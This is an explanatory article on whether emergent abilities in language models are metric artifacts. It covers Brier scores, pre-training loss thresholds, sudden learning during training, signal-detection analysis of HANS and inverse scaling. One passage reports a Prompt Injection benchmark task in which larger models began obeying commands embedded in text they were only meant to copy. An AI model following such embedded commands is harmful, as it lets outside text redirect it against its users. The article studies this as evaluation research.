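Many reported emergent abilities, including those on Word in Context and MMLU, involve choosing from a short list of answers. There is no long string of tokens to get right, so *p*^*L* doesn't apply, but the score is discontinuous. A model that raises its probability for the correct one of two options from 40% to 49% still gets no credit, while at 51% it gets full credit.

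Accuracy over a whole test jumps only if models start answering many of its questions correctly within a narrow range of sizes. If this happens at different sizes for different questions, accuracy rises gradually, even if the improvement on each question is sudden.

A preference for one option can make accuracy rise suddenly even when models improve gradually with scale. Suppose that a test has two options, A and B, each correct half the time. A small model gives A a probability of 65% on every question. A larger model gives A 70% when A is correct and 60% when B is correct. Both models always choose A and score 50%, but the larger one has started to tell the questions apart. Accuracy will rise only when the probability for A drops below 50% on questions where B is correct. If most of those questions are about equally hard, they will cross that threshold at about the same scale, and accuracy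 will rise sharply. HANS also scores each answer as simply right or wrong, since its accuracy depends only on the model's top label.

The Brier score avoids the cutoff by using the probabilities directly. For each option, it takes the difference between the model's probability and the right value, which is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others. It squares these differences, adds them up for each question and averages over the *n* questions:

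Brier score = (1/*n*) Σᵢ Σⱼ (*p*ᵢⱼ − *y*ᵢⱼ)²,

where *p*ᵢⱼ is the probability that the model gives to option *j* of question *i*, and *y*ᵢⱼ is the right value. Lower is better, and a perfect score is 0. In the example, the small model scores 0.545 and the larger one 0.45, although their accuracy is the same. (For two options, some researchers report half of this value.)

Schaeffer and colleagues applied the Brier score to BIG-Bench tasks on which LaMDA's multiple choice grade had jumped, and the jumps disappeared.

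Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) pointed out a weakness of this test in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. A Brier score can improve without any progress on the task. Suppose a test has four options per question, and each option is correct equally often. A model that always gives the first option 100% has a Brier score of 1.5, while one that gives every option 25% scores 0.75. Neither uses the question, so a series of models that moved gradually from the first pattern to the second would show smooth improvement while learning nothing about the answers.

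Du and colleagues therefore count only scores below 0.75 as better than guessing on such a test. They calculated the corresponding thresholds for four LaMDA tasks in the 2023 paper and concluded that only the largest model had beaten them. For this, they had to guess how Schaeffer and colleagues had scaled the scores in their graph. If the guess is right, LaMDA's smooth curves lie mostly in the range where a model would score better by giving every option the same probability.

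A model can score worse than guessing and still know something about the answer. If a model gives A 90% when A is correct and 80% when B is correct, its Brier score is 0.65, which is worse than the 0.5 it would get by always answering 50–50. The model does distinguish the two kinds of question, but its confidence in A worsens its score more than this ability improves it. The average probability it gives the correct option does reflect this ability. That average is 55%, compared with 50% for a model that ignores the question.

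### A turning point in pre-training loss

Du and colleagues used both measures in their own experiment. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text, and tested them about every 43 billion tokens. They plotted performance against pre-training loss, the model's average error in predicting its training text. Models of different sizes with the same loss performed about equally well on all 12 test sets.

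On eight of the test sets, performance improved from the start as the loss fell. On MMLU, C-Eval (a Chinese exam set), and English and Chinese versions of GSM8K (math word problems), performance stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to improve. Another 28 models, with up to 6 billion parameters and at most 500 billion training tokens, stayed near chance on all four.

They then rescored MMLU and C-Eval:

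| Metric | Loss above about 2.2 | Loss below about 2.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Near 25%, the level of guessing | Rises |
| Average probability of the correct option | No clear improvement | Rises |
| Brier score | Improves, but stays no better than 0.75 | Improves past 0.75 |

For these two tests, the result directly counters the claim that all-or-nothing scoring causes the flat stretch. The probability of the correct option is the most informative of the three measures because it would have shown a growing ability to tell right answers from wrong ones even if the model still chose the same letter every time.

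Results on RACE, one of the other eight test sets, count against the possibility that the models may have had the knowledge earlier but failed to understand multiple-choice prompts. RACE is a reading test that also consists of multiple-choice exam questions with worked examples in the prompt, and the models improved on it from the beginning. Du and colleagues suspect that the models improved later on MMLU because it is harder, since it requires outside knowledge while RACE supplies the article that contains the answer.

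Their result is less informative about sharpness and predictability. Performance climbs gradually after the turning point, whereas it jumps suddenly in the best-known examples of emergence. The 2.2 threshold also could not have been used to make a forecast for another model family, because pre-training loss depends on the training text and on how the model divides it into tokens, so the same loss means different things for different families. Du and colleagues therefore redefined an emergent ability as one that is absent from models with higher pre-training loss and present in models with lower loss. This definition keeps the threshold but no longer requires the change to be sudden.

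### Smooth losses and unpredictable answers

Wei and colleagues had already reported evidence that both sides could use. On six emergent BIG-Bench tasks, LaMDA's loss on the correct answer fell as the model grew, even while its scores stayed close to chance. This fits the idea that the metric hides smooth progress. On the three multiple-choice tasks, however, the average log-probabilities of right and wrong answers moved together at first and separated only at about the scale where accuracy rose. One of these tasks had only 32 questions, so its curve may be noisy.

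So a model can get better at predicting an answer without getting better at choosing it. For example, a small model might give the correct answer a probability of 2% and a wrong one 3%, with the remaining 95% spread over other continuations. A larger model, which has learned what answers to such questions look like, might give the same two answers 4% and 6%. The correct answer is now twice as likely, but it still has only 40% of the two answers' combined probability, so the larger model still chooses the wrong one.

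*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) measured how much the choice of metric matters, using five model families and 12 multiple-choice benchmarks. For each question, the researchers calculated the correlation between score and training compute, where 1 means that more compute always gave a better score. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the log-probability of the correct answer had a correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. The share fell to 40% when they compared the probability of the correct answer only with those of the other options. Converting the results to Brier scores made little difference, but converting them to accuracy lowered the correlations again.

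The 2024 paper, which shares three authors with the 2023 one, therefore qualifies the earlier advice to use continuous metrics. The Brier score removes the cutoff, but it still depends on the probabilities of the wrong options, which change with scale in their own ways. The low correlations are not evidence of capability thresholds, because a score that rises and falls as models grow would produce them as readily as one that stays flat and then jumps.

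### Jumps during training

In their 2023 argument, Schaeffer and colleagues assume that loss on the task falls smoothly. The power laws that support this assumption describe averages over large amounts of text, and an average can be smooth even if its parts are not. Eric Michaud and colleagues proposed that language models learn many separate skills, each abruptly, and that the sum of these steps looks like a smooth curve. Schaeffer and colleagues discussed this idea in 2023 and called for more research on it.

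Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) provide some of the most direct recent evidence in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*. They studied Pythia, a family of language models with copies saved throughout training. They used five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten random seeds for each. In one task, the model is given a sequence of numbers that starts to repeat and has to predict the next number. The probability of the correct number stayed very low for much of training, then rose sharply between one saved copy and the next, usually 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000. The timing varied by seed, and some of the smaller models never learned the task. Larger models learned it earlier on average, and at 160 and 410 million parameters, all ten seeds at each size learned it.

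The jump coincided with a change inside the model. Transformers have attention heads, components that determine which earlier tokens the model draws on at each point. Baherwani and colleagues copied the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the first saved copy of the model that solved the task into the one before it. The earlier copy then recovered most of the improvement, which a scoring rule alone could not produce.

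Even a continuous metric like probability can make progress look more sudden than it is. A rise from one in a million to one in a hundred is invisible on a graph that runs from 0 to 1, even though it cuts the loss by two thirds. The researchers also trained small transformers on artificial tasks and tracked the loss itself. In one task, the model is given 16 random bits and has to work out 16 new ones, each depending on whether the sum of three particular earlier bits is odd or even. The loss on a new bit stayed level for a long time, then dropped suddenly when attention heads had learned to attend to the right three bits.

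That task almost guarantees a plateau, because knowing two of the three bits gives no information about the answer. A second artificial task, in which each new cell depends on a few neighbouring cells in the previous row, is less extreme. Its loss fell smoothly when the rows were short and abruptly when they were long. Much natural text probably offers more partial clues than the first task, so it is hard to say how common such plateaus are in ordinary language learning.

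The experiments also measured changes during training, whereas Wei and colleagues compared finished models of different sizes. Larger models learned the tasks sooner, so if training always stops after the same number of steps, small models will tend to lack the ability and large ones to have it. But since the timing is partly random, the share of models that succeed can rise gradually with size even if each one learns suddenly. Researchers usually train only one large model of each size, so their graphs can show a jump where an average over many seeds would show a gradual rise. All the Pythia models in the study had fewer than a billion parameters, and the tasks were simple. Most of the analysis used a single prompt per task, so it shows more clearly how one answer changes than how accuracy on a varied test would.

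*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* does not rule out such findings. Schaeffer and colleagues write that some reported emergent abilities seem to come from the analysis, but that they do not claim language models can't have such abilities. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, similarly says that the choice of metric explains some reported cases, but that researchers have also seen sharp changes in continuous metrics, in the loss on single examples and in models' internal representations. The review considers it an open question which jumps in behaviour reflect a change of internal mechanism.

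An ability can also seem absent because a prompt fails to bring it out. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Charlie Snell and colleagues in which fine-tuning brought out abilities that smaller models had but could not use. Most of the curves in the original paper on emergence come from prompted models, so some may show the point at which a model becomes able to follow the prompt.

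## Does the late rise on HANS disappear under a different metric?

Each answer on HANS is a single label, so a jump in accuracy can't come from a metric that requires many tokens to be right at once. But accuracy still has a cut-off, because an item counts as correct only when the right label scores higher than the wrong one.

### A smooth change that looks sudden

Suppose that a model gives each HANS item a probability of entailment and a probability of non-entailment. Its margin on the item is the log-odds of the right answer:

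*m* = ln(*p*(right) / *p*(wrong)).

The item scores 1 if *m* is above zero and 0 otherwise. Now suppose that the margins on a set of items follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The share of items with a positive margin is then

accuracy = Φ(μ/σ),

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *x*. The table shows what happens when the mean margin rises in equal steps.

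| Mean margin μ | Probability of the right answer on a typical item | Accuracy if σ = 2 | Accuracy if σ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 27% | 31% | about 0% |
| −0.5 | 38% | 40% | 2% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 60% | 98% |
| 1 | 73% | 69% | 100% |

The typical item improves by the same amount whether the items differ a lot (σ = 2) or are nearly alike (σ = 0.25). When they differ a lot, they cross the cut-off at different times and accuracy rises gradually. When they are nearly alike, almost all of them cross between −0.5 and 0.5, and accuracy rises eight times as steeply at the midpoint.

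On HANS, the crossing would occur on the non-entailment half, because a model that follows the shortcut has positive margins on the entailment half and negative margins on the other. Three increasingly large models might give the correct label a probability of 1%, 10% and 40% on the non-entailment items. If the items are nearly alike and the entailment half stays correct, all three models score about 50%, and the next larger one may score close to 100%.

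### Do HANS items cross the cut-off together?

Items from the same template differ mainly in their interchangeable nouns and verbs, so their margins should be similar. Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020), in *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, provide evidence that results on these items rise and fall together. They fine-tuned each of several models ten times with different random seeds and measured how much accuracy varied.

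If *C*ᵢ is 1 when a model gets item *i* right and 0 when it gets it wrong, the variance of accuracy over *N* items has two parts:

Var(accuracy) = (1/*N*²) Σᵢ Var(*C*ᵢ) + (2/*N*²) Σᵢ<ⱼ Cov(*C*ᵢ, *C*ⱼ).

The sum of the variances reflects how much the answers to individual items change from run to run. The sum of the covariances reflects how much they change together. For BERT, the square roots of these quantities, in percentage points, were:

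| | MNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of accuracy | 0.24 | 1.51 |
| Part from individual items | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Part from items changing together | 0.16 | 1.51 |

If its items were independent, HANS accuracy would vary by only 0.10 points, less than MNLI accuracy, because HANS has so many items (30,000). It actually varies by 1.51 points, as much as a test with only about 130 independent items would (30,000 × (0.10/1.51)²). McCoy and colleagues divided HANS into a similar number of categories, 114, by template version and key word (such as "believed" or "thought") for their experiment with human readers, but the match may be a coincidence.

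Zhou and colleagues also plotted the correlation between every pair of items during training. The HANS plot had clear blocks of strongly correlated items, and the blocks followed the templates. The MNLI plot had no such blocks.

Different runs of the same model can therefore get very different scores on a whole construction. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy and colleagues found that accuracy across runs of BERT ranged from 5% to 55% on non-entailed lexical overlap items, and from 0% to 66% on swaps of subject and object. Accuracy on the other five parts of HANS was reasonably stable.

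The margin model predicts that runs will differ most when the margins are close to zero, because a small shift there changes many answers, whereas far below zero it changes none. The results of Bhargava and colleagues fit this prediction. With their own trainer, the standard deviation of HANS accuracy between runs was at most 0.4 points for the four smallest BERT models, 4 points for BERT-base, 2.4 for BERT-large and 1 for RoBERTa-large. Zhou and colleagues compared stability on HANS and MNLI, adjusting for test-set size. They found that ESIM, an older model that follows the shortcut almost perfectly, was about as stable on HANS as on MNLI, while BERT-large was 18 times less stable.

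This doesn't prove that the margins improve smoothly. If models learned each construction suddenly, at a moment that depended on the seed, runs would also differ most in the middle of the rise. The correlations show that many items change together, which both explanations require.

The items also move together only partly. In the 2019 tests, BERT correctly classified about half of the non-entailed clauses that follow words such as "if" or "unless", so the margins within that template must have fallen on both sides of zero. It scored 0% on clauses outside the conditional, as in the premise "Unless the authors saw the students, the doctors resigned" and the hypothesis "The doctors resigned". If the 15 non-entailment templates cross the cut-off at different model sizes, overall accuracy will rise in up to 15 steps of about three points each. A large jump between two neighbouring sizes requires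 several templates to cross between them.

Models do much better on naturally written items with high word overlap than on HANS items. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) compares non-entailed HANS items with non-entailed MNLI items in which more than 80% of the hypothesis words appear in the premise. Models fine-tuned on MNLI got 56.2% of the HANS items right and 93.6% of the MNLI ones. The gap is partly due to difficulty, since HANS relies on constructions that are rare in MNLI, such as "Probably the artists saw the authors". A late rise on HANS therefore need not mean that models get better at handling word overlap in general at the same late stage.

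### Separating response bias from discrimination

The margin model does not explain why the margins change. On the non-entailment half, they improve if a model gets better at distinguishing entailment from non-entailment, or if it becomes less likely to answer "entailment" regardless of the item.

*Using Focal Loss to Fight Shallow Heuristics* (2022) contains an extreme example. Focal loss gives less weight to training examples the model already classifies confidently, and a parameter γ sets how much less. With γ = 0, which is ordinary training, BERT got 99% of entailed lexical overlap items right and 7% of non-entailed ones, where the shortcut fails. With γ = 10, it got 15% and 91%, but the mean of the two stayed at 53%. An older model, InferSent, went from almost always answering "entailment" to almost never doing so.

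Signal detection theory separates the two kinds of change. Psychologists use it, for example, in memory tests where people say whether they have seen an item before. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026) gives the standard version for such a test. Applied to HANS, it assumes that each item produces some amount of evidence for entailment. The evidence follows a normal distribution with mean *d*′/2 for entailed items and −*d*′/2 for non-entailed ones, and a standard deviation of 1 for both. The model answers "entailment" if the evidence exceeds a criterion *c*. If *E* and *N* are the accuracies on the entailment and non-entailment halves, then

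*E* = Φ(*d*′/2 − *c*) and *N* = Φ(*d*′/2 + *c*).

Solving for the two unknowns gives

*d*′ = *z*(*E*) + *z*(*N*) and *c* = (*z*(*N*) − *z*(*E*)) / 2,

where *z* is the inverse of Φ. The distance between the two distributions, *d*′, measures discrimination. The criterion measures response bias, and a negative *c* means that the model favours "entailment". A model that gives this answer with the same probability *q* on every item has *d*′ = *z*(*q*) + *z*(1 − *q*) = 0, whatever *q* is. In the focal loss experiment, *d*′ fell from about 0.9 to 0.3, so the model became slightly worse at telling the items apart while its accuracy on the non-entailment half soared.

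For a given *d*′, accuracy over both halves is highest when *c* = 0, where it equals Φ(*d*′/2). The maximum is therefore 69% for a *d*′ of 1, 84% for 2 and 93% for 3. Under these assumptions, the 82% that RoBERTa-large reached on HANS requires a *d*′ of at least 1.8. This limits the artifact argument, because although a strong response bias can hide an ability to discriminate on the flat part of the curve, a change in bias alone can't produce the high scores at the end.

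Discrimination and criterion can be separated approximately in language models. In *Represented but misread* (2026), models judged whether texts were written by AI, and the prompt stated what share of the texts were AI-written. Raising the stated share from 20% to 80% moved the criterion towards "AI" in 48 of 72 comparisons and left discrimination roughly unchanged. In the other 24, the criterion did not move because the models gave nearly every text the same answer at either share. Many of the smaller models in HANS experiments also give nearly every item the same answer, which makes their *d*′ hard to measure.

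Models fine-tuned on MNLI also seem to favour "entailment" when they are unsure. Bhargava and colleagues took training examples on which BERT and RoBERTa had low confidence and misspelled 30% of the content words. When they did this by replacing characters, BERT's accuracy rose by 36 points on entailed pairs and fell by 24 on contradictions. RoBERTa's accuracy changed in the same direction on each label. The misspelled pairs contained less usable information, so the gain on entailed pairs can hardly reflect better inference.

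### *d*′ during fine-tuning

Bandel and colleagues did not calculate *d*′, but we can do so by applying the formula to their median accuracies on lexical overlap items after one epoch and after six. The table also shows the accuracy each model would reach with the same *d*′ and no bias.

| Model | Epochs | *d*′ | Criterion *c* | Accuracy without bias, Φ(*d*′/2) | Actual mean of halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
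| BERT-base | 1 | 0.13 | −1.86 | 53% | 50% |
| BERT-base | 6 | 0.14 | −0.23 | 53% | 53% |
| BERT-large | 1 | 0.75 | −0.97 | 65% | 59% |
| BERT-large | 6 | 1.41 | −0.24 | 76% | 75% |
| RoBERTa-base | 1 | 1.21 | −1.91 | 73% | 55% |
| RoBERTa-base | 6 | 2.79 | −0.66 | 92% | 87% |
| RoBERTa-large | 1 | 3.77 | −0.99 | 97% | 91% |
| RoBERTa-large | 6 | 4.08 | −0.61 | 98% | 96% |

BERT-base largely stopped favouring "entailment" between the first and sixth epochs, but it did not get better at telling the items apart. Nearly all of the drop in its HEUR score was therefore a change in response bias. BERT-large and RoBERTa-base did improve, with *d*′ roughly doubling in both. The two values for RoBERTa-large are too close together and too near the ceiling to show much change.

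RoBERTa-base is the clearest case of accuracy understating an ability. After one epoch it scored 55%, about the same as BERT-base after six, but its *d*′ was more than eight times as high. It could already distinguish many of the pairs, and without its strong bias it would have scored about 73%. The later rise to 87% required both a higher *d*′ and a weaker bias. If *d*′ had grown to 2.79 while the criterion stayed at −1.91, accuracy would have reached only about 65%.

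Across model sizes, however, the flat stretch and the late rise remain after response bias is removed. For the three BERT models smaller than BERT-base, *d*′ lies between −0.12 and 0.21 at both stages. After six epochs, it is 0.05 for BERT-tiny, −0.03 for BERT-mini, 0.13 for BERT-medium, 0.14 for BERT-base and 1.41 for BERT-large. For this family and this way of fine-tuning, BERT-base appears to lack the ability, rather than have it with response bias masking it.

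With longer training, though, Tu and colleagues got the same network to 76%, which requires a *d*′ of at least 1.4 under the same assumptions. That matches BERT-large after six epochs in the table. The point at which discrimination starts to rise therefore depends on fine-tuning as well as size, as it does for accuracy.

These values of *d*′ are rough for several reasons:

- Each accuracy is a median over six runs. The medians for the two halves may come from different runs, and *d*′ calculated from medians is not the median of the runs' own *d*′ values. This matters because runs of BERT differ so widely on the non-entailed items.
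- The formula assumes normal distributions with equal variance. Templates produce clusters, so a model may master one construction and fail completely on another. Its *d*′ would then describe neither. A single pair of accuracies can't show whether the assumption holds.
- Scores near 0% or 100% make *d*′ very sensitive. For BERT-tiny after one epoch (99.9% and 0.2%), rounding alone allows any value from 0 to about 0.5.

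The difference in *d*′ between BERT-base and RoBERTa-base is large enough that moderate errors of this kind would not eliminate it. Small differences, such as the one between BERT-medium and BERT-base, are not meaningful.

### Continuous scores on HANS

*d*′ removes response bias, but it is still calculated from right and wrong answers. The model's probabilities would test the artifact argument more directly. A search found no study that reports probabilities, log-odds or loss on HANS across several sizes of a model fine-tuned on MNLI. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) examines predicted probabilities on HANS and moves the decision threshold, but only for one large prompted model.

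The closest evidence concerns a newer kind of model. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, 2026) tested seven "typed decision models", which return a probability for each permitted answer without generating text. They come from several developers and have between 0.42 and 27 billion parameters. Delaunay gave them 300 HANS items, half of them entailed, and added the probabilities of neutral and contradiction to get the probability of non-entailment. A model that always answers 50–50 has a Brier score of 0.5 on this test, and lower is better. The last column, which combines lexical overlap and subsequence items, is calculated from the other published figures.

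| Model | Parameters | Accuracy | Brier score | Non-entailed constituent items | Other non-entailed items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laya | 0.42B | 74% | 0.42 | 16% | 89% |
| Tev1 | 0.8B | 68% | 0.49 | 21% | 69% |
| d1 | 3B | 94% | 0.11 | 88% | 91% |
| Tev1 | 4B | 93% | 0.11 | 88% | 89% |
| Nimble | 9B | 89% | 0.20 | 73% | 86% |
| Clef-Flash | 9B | 92% | 0.12 | 95% | 91% |
| Clef | 27B | 92% | 0.12 | 90% | 78% |

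Delaunay describes the result as "a sharp capacity threshold", and the gap between the small and large models is as clear in the Brier score as in accuracy. The best comparison is between the two Tev1 models, which have the same developer and build on the 0.8-billion and 4-billion-parameter versions of Qwen 3.5. Overconfidence accounts for part of the small models' poor Brier scores. Delaunay corrected for this with temperature scaling, which makes all of a model's probabilities more or less extreme by the same factor. That lowered the smaller Tev1 model's score from 0.49 to 0.41, still far above the larger model's 0.11. Their *d*′, calculated from the accuracies on the two halves, is 1.3 for the smaller model and 3.3 for the larger.

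So the difference between small and large models remains under a continuous metric here. It is unclear whether the change is sharp, because the study includes no model between 0.8 and 3 billion parameters, and the Brier score could fall steadily across that range. The difference also depends on the construction. Laya, the smallest model, handles non-entailed lexical overlap and subsequence items as well as the larger Tev1 model does, and fails almost only on constituent items. These make up 160 of the 300 items but only a third of the full HANS set, which lowers the small models' overall scores.

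All seven models had extra training for making decisions, and they differ in much besides size, which further complicates the comparison. When Delaunay made the ordinary 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 choose an answer with a single token, it had a Brier score of 0.17 and an accuracy of 89%, so most of the larger Tev1 model's ability seems to come from the underlying language model. There was no such comparison for the smaller Tev1 model.

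For models fine-tuned on MNLI, the missing measurement would be fairly easy to make. Researchers could fine-tune the existing BERT sizes, and ideally a few new ones between BERT-medium and BERT-large, using many seeds for each size. For every HANS item, they would record the log-odds of entailment against neutral and contradiction combined. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) takes a similar approach to factual questions, using the log-probability of a model's answer as the evidence in a signal detection analysis.

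The log-odds would show how the margins move and how much they vary between items. Merging neutral and contradiction leaves HANS with only one wrong option per item, which avoids the shifts among wrong options that Schaeffer and colleagues described in 2024.

Researchers could separate discrimination from bias without choosing a cut-off by calculating the area under the curve (AUC). *AMR4NLI* (2023), which uses it on other NLI datasets, defines it as the probability that a randomly chosen entailed pair gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-entailed one. A model that can't tell them apart gets 50%, however strongly it favours one label. It would be best to compare pairs with the same construction, such as entailed passives with non-entailed passives, since a model may favour "entailment" more for some constructions than for others.

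Under the same assumptions, AUC equals Φ(*d*′/√2), so the *d*′ values above can be converted into predicted AUCs. On lexical overlap items, BERT-base should have an AUC of about 54% after either one epoch or six, while RoBERTa-base should already have an AUC of about 80% after one epoch, when its accuracy is 55%. If AUC climbed steadily from BERT-tiny to BERT-large, the cut-off would explain most of the flat stretch in accuracy. If AUC stayed near 50% up to BERT-base, the smaller models would have no hidden ability to tell the pairs apart, and measurements at sizes between BERT-base and BERT-large would show how suddenly that ability appears.

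## How does a distractor task produce inverse and U-shaped scaling?

Language models get worse at some tasks as they grow. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) defines inverse scaling as a decline in task performance as a model gets better at its original training objective, predicting text. If performance recovers in still larger models, the curve is U-shaped. One proposed explanation for both shapes is that models first learn an easier task and do it instead of the real one.

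### The Inverse Scaling Prize

McKenzie and colleagues suspected that training on human text teaches models to fail at certain tasks, and ran a public contest to find examples. Each entry included a dataset and results from several sizes of GPT-3. The organizers then ran the same items on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind to catch entries that only exploited a quirk of GPT-3. The models' training compute ranged from about 10^18 to 10^23 operations.

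Crowdworkers answered a sample of each winning task and agreed with 98% to 100% of the official answers. This check matters because anyone could produce inverse scaling by swapping the right and wrong answers in an ordinary quiz.

The contest drew 99 submissions over two rounds, and 11 of them won a third prize of $5,000. The organizers gave no larger prizes, partly because many entries did not show that the failure would matter in practice. They sorted the winning tasks by four proposed causes:

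| Proposed cause | Winning tasks | Example of the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Strong prior: memorized text outweighs the prompt | Resisting Correction, Memo Trap, Redefine, Prompt Injection | The prompt redefines π as 462, but the model gives its first digit as 3 |
| Unwanted imitation of errors in the training text | Modus Tollens | The model rejects a valid deduction that people also tend to get wrong |
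| Distractor task: an easier task that resembles the real one | NeQA, Sig Figs, Into the Unknown, Pattern Match Suppression | The model rounds to two decimal places instead of two significant figures |
| Spurious few-shot: correct but misleading examples in the prompt | Hindsight Neglect, Repetitive Algebra | After examples in which every good bet paid off, the model approves of a bad bet that happened to win |

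The categories overlap. Wei and colleagues, in their paper on U-shaped scaling, name a possible distractor task for each of the 11 winning tasks. For Memo Trap, where the model has to give a famous quotation a new ending, the distractor task is reciting the original ending. Because this explanation is so easy to fit to every case, it needs separate evidence that models do the distractor task well and the real task badly.

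### The three stages

NeQA, one of the winning tasks, consists of ordinary multiple-choice questions with "not" added after "is". McKenzie and colleagues use this one to explain the distractor account:

A beagle is not a type of …? (A) dog (B) pigeon

The real task is to answer the negated question, and the distractor task is to recall what a beagle is. As models grow, they should go through three stages:

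1. The smallest models cannot handle the question format. They choose more or less at random and score about 50%.
2. Larger models connect "beagle" with "dog", but the "not" does not change their choice. They pick A, and accuracy falls below 50%.
3. Still larger models also take account of the "not" and pick B, so accuracy rises.

Whether a family of models shows inverse or U-shaped scaling depends on which sizes it includes. Accuracy only falls if the largest model is still at stage 2, and only rises if the smallest model has already reached stage 2.

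The fall below 50% is the most informative part of the curve because it shows that the model's answers depend on what the questions say. A model that scores 26% on a two-option test would score 74% if someone reversed all its answers. A preference for A or B can't produce such a score if each letter is correct equally often, and in signal detection terms the score corresponds to a negative *d*′.

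On NeQA, most model families stayed near 50% accuracy up to about 10^22 training operations and then fell below it. McKenzie and colleagues also tested copies of Anthropic's models saved during training, and NeQA accuracy fell as training continued at every model size. They had less evidence for stage 3, which they suggested could happen in larger models. They thought a recovery was plausible for the distractor and few-shot tasks, but harder to predict for the others.

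In the Prompt Injection task, the model has to repeat or capitalize sentences and ignore any commands in them. Performance improved up to about 10^21 operations, as models learned to copy the sentences, and then got worse as they began to obey the commands. McKenzie and colleagues call this inverted-U scaling.

### Larger models and better prompts

Wei and colleagues ran all 11 tasks on PaLM, whose 540-billion-parameter version used about five times as much training compute as any model in the contest. Scaling became U-shaped on six tasks and remained inverse on four. On the other task, Repetitive Algebra, performance improved with each increase in scale.

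Wei and colleagues also tried adding one solved example to the prompt, either alone or with written reasoning (chain-of-thought prompting). The table gives accuracy in percent and omits Prompt Injection, which they scored by loss and classed as inverse scaling.

| Task | 1B | 8B | 62B | 540B | Shape | 540B, one example | 540B, example with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeQA | 43.7 | 46.3 | 29.0 | 40.0 | U | 52.7 | 89.0 |
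| Memo Trap | 54.6 | 33.5 | 31.0 | 40.2 | U | 57.8 | 82.5 |
| Modus Tollens | 100.0 | 0.0 | 57.7 | 76.0 | U | 50.5 | 100.0 |
| Sig Figs | 40.8 | 37.8 | 26.8 | 59.9 | U | 74.2 | 32.5 |
| Hindsight Neglect | 46.7 | 20.0 | 44.8 | 88.3 | U | 84.1 | 97.1 |
| Resisting Correction | 92.6 | 72.8 | 76.7 | 82.7 | U | 98.4 | 98.1 |
| Repetitive Algebra | 22.0 | 39.9 | 44.6 | 90.6 | Positive | 89.6 | 64.5 |
| Into the Unknown | 50.4 | 49.6 | 36.0 | 36.7 | Inverse | 47.9 | 83.4 |
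| Redefine | 71.5 | 64.7 | 56.7 | 44.1 | Inverse | 69.1 | 71.4 |
| Pattern Match Suppression | 4.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | Inverse | 24.4 | 52.2 |

The largest model can still fail at a task whose scaling curve is U-shaped. On four of the six U-shaped tasks, the 540B model scored lower than the 1B model, and Wei and colleagues warn that the tasks are not solved. Only Sig Figs and Hindsight Neglect show the full pattern the distractor account predicts, in which accuracy starts near 50%, drops well below it and ends above it.

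Each classification also rests on only four model sizes. On Prompt Injection, the loss went from 0.3 to 1.8, 2.2 and then 1.7. The largest model did somewhat better than the one before it, so this curve could also be called U-shaped. An earlier version of the paper counted one U-shaped task too few because Jason Wei had accidentally swapped two of the 62B scores. The smallest model was trained on 40 billion tokens, while each of the others was trained on 780 billion.

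One solved example, drawn at random for each question, turned three of the four inverse curves into U-shaped ones and made the fourth, Redefine, roughly flat. But when Wei and colleagues used the same hand-picked example for every question, Pattern Match Suppression stayed inverse, and the 540B model got 0.2% right, compared with 24.4% with random examples.

Adding written reasoning to the example helped more, and accuracy on NeQA, Into the Unknown, Redefine and Hindsight Neglect rose from the smallest model to the largest. But the 540B model's score on Sig Figs fell from 72.8% with the same example without reasoning to 32.5% with it. The scoring also changed, because the model now had to write its answer in a set format, whereas the researchers had previously compared the probabilities of the listed options. The 1B model's accuracy on Memo Trap dropped from 55% to under 5%. Some of the positive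 scaling may therefore come from small models failing to write a usable answer.

Wei and colleagues did not test why the curves turn upwards, and they call the distractor account speculative. They point out that measuring the distractor task alone would not show whether the account is right, because the skills it needs may help with the real task as well as compete with it. For example, a model needs to know what a beagle is to reliably answer either the original question or its negation.

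### Negated questions as two skills

Zhang, Yasunaga and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Positive Scaling*, measured the two skills separately. They built a larger version of NeQA, with 1,718 questions, and ran most of their tests on 100 of them. These 100 came from sources where larger models did clearly better on the original questions without "not", which makes any drop in accuracy on the negated versions easier to see.

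They proposed that accuracy depends on question answering and on negation understanding. Let *a* be the model's accuracy on the plain question and *n* the chance that the negation registers. If it registers, the model reverses its answer and is right whenever it knew the plain answer. If it doesn't, the model gives its usual answer and is right only when it had the plain question wrong. So

accuracy = *n*·*a* + (1 − *n*)(1 − *a*).

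Three invented models show how this produces a U:

| Model | *a* | *n* | Accuracy on negated questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.5 | 0 | 50% |
| Medium | 0.8 | 0.1 | 26% |
| Large | 0.9 | 0.9 | 82% |

The medium model knows more than the small one and scores about half as much. Rearranging the formula makes the reason plainer:

accuracy = 1/2 + (2*a* − 1)(2*n* − 1)/2.

Every gain in knowledge lowers the score while *n* is below one half, because 2*n* − 1 is then negative, and raises the score once *n* passes one half.

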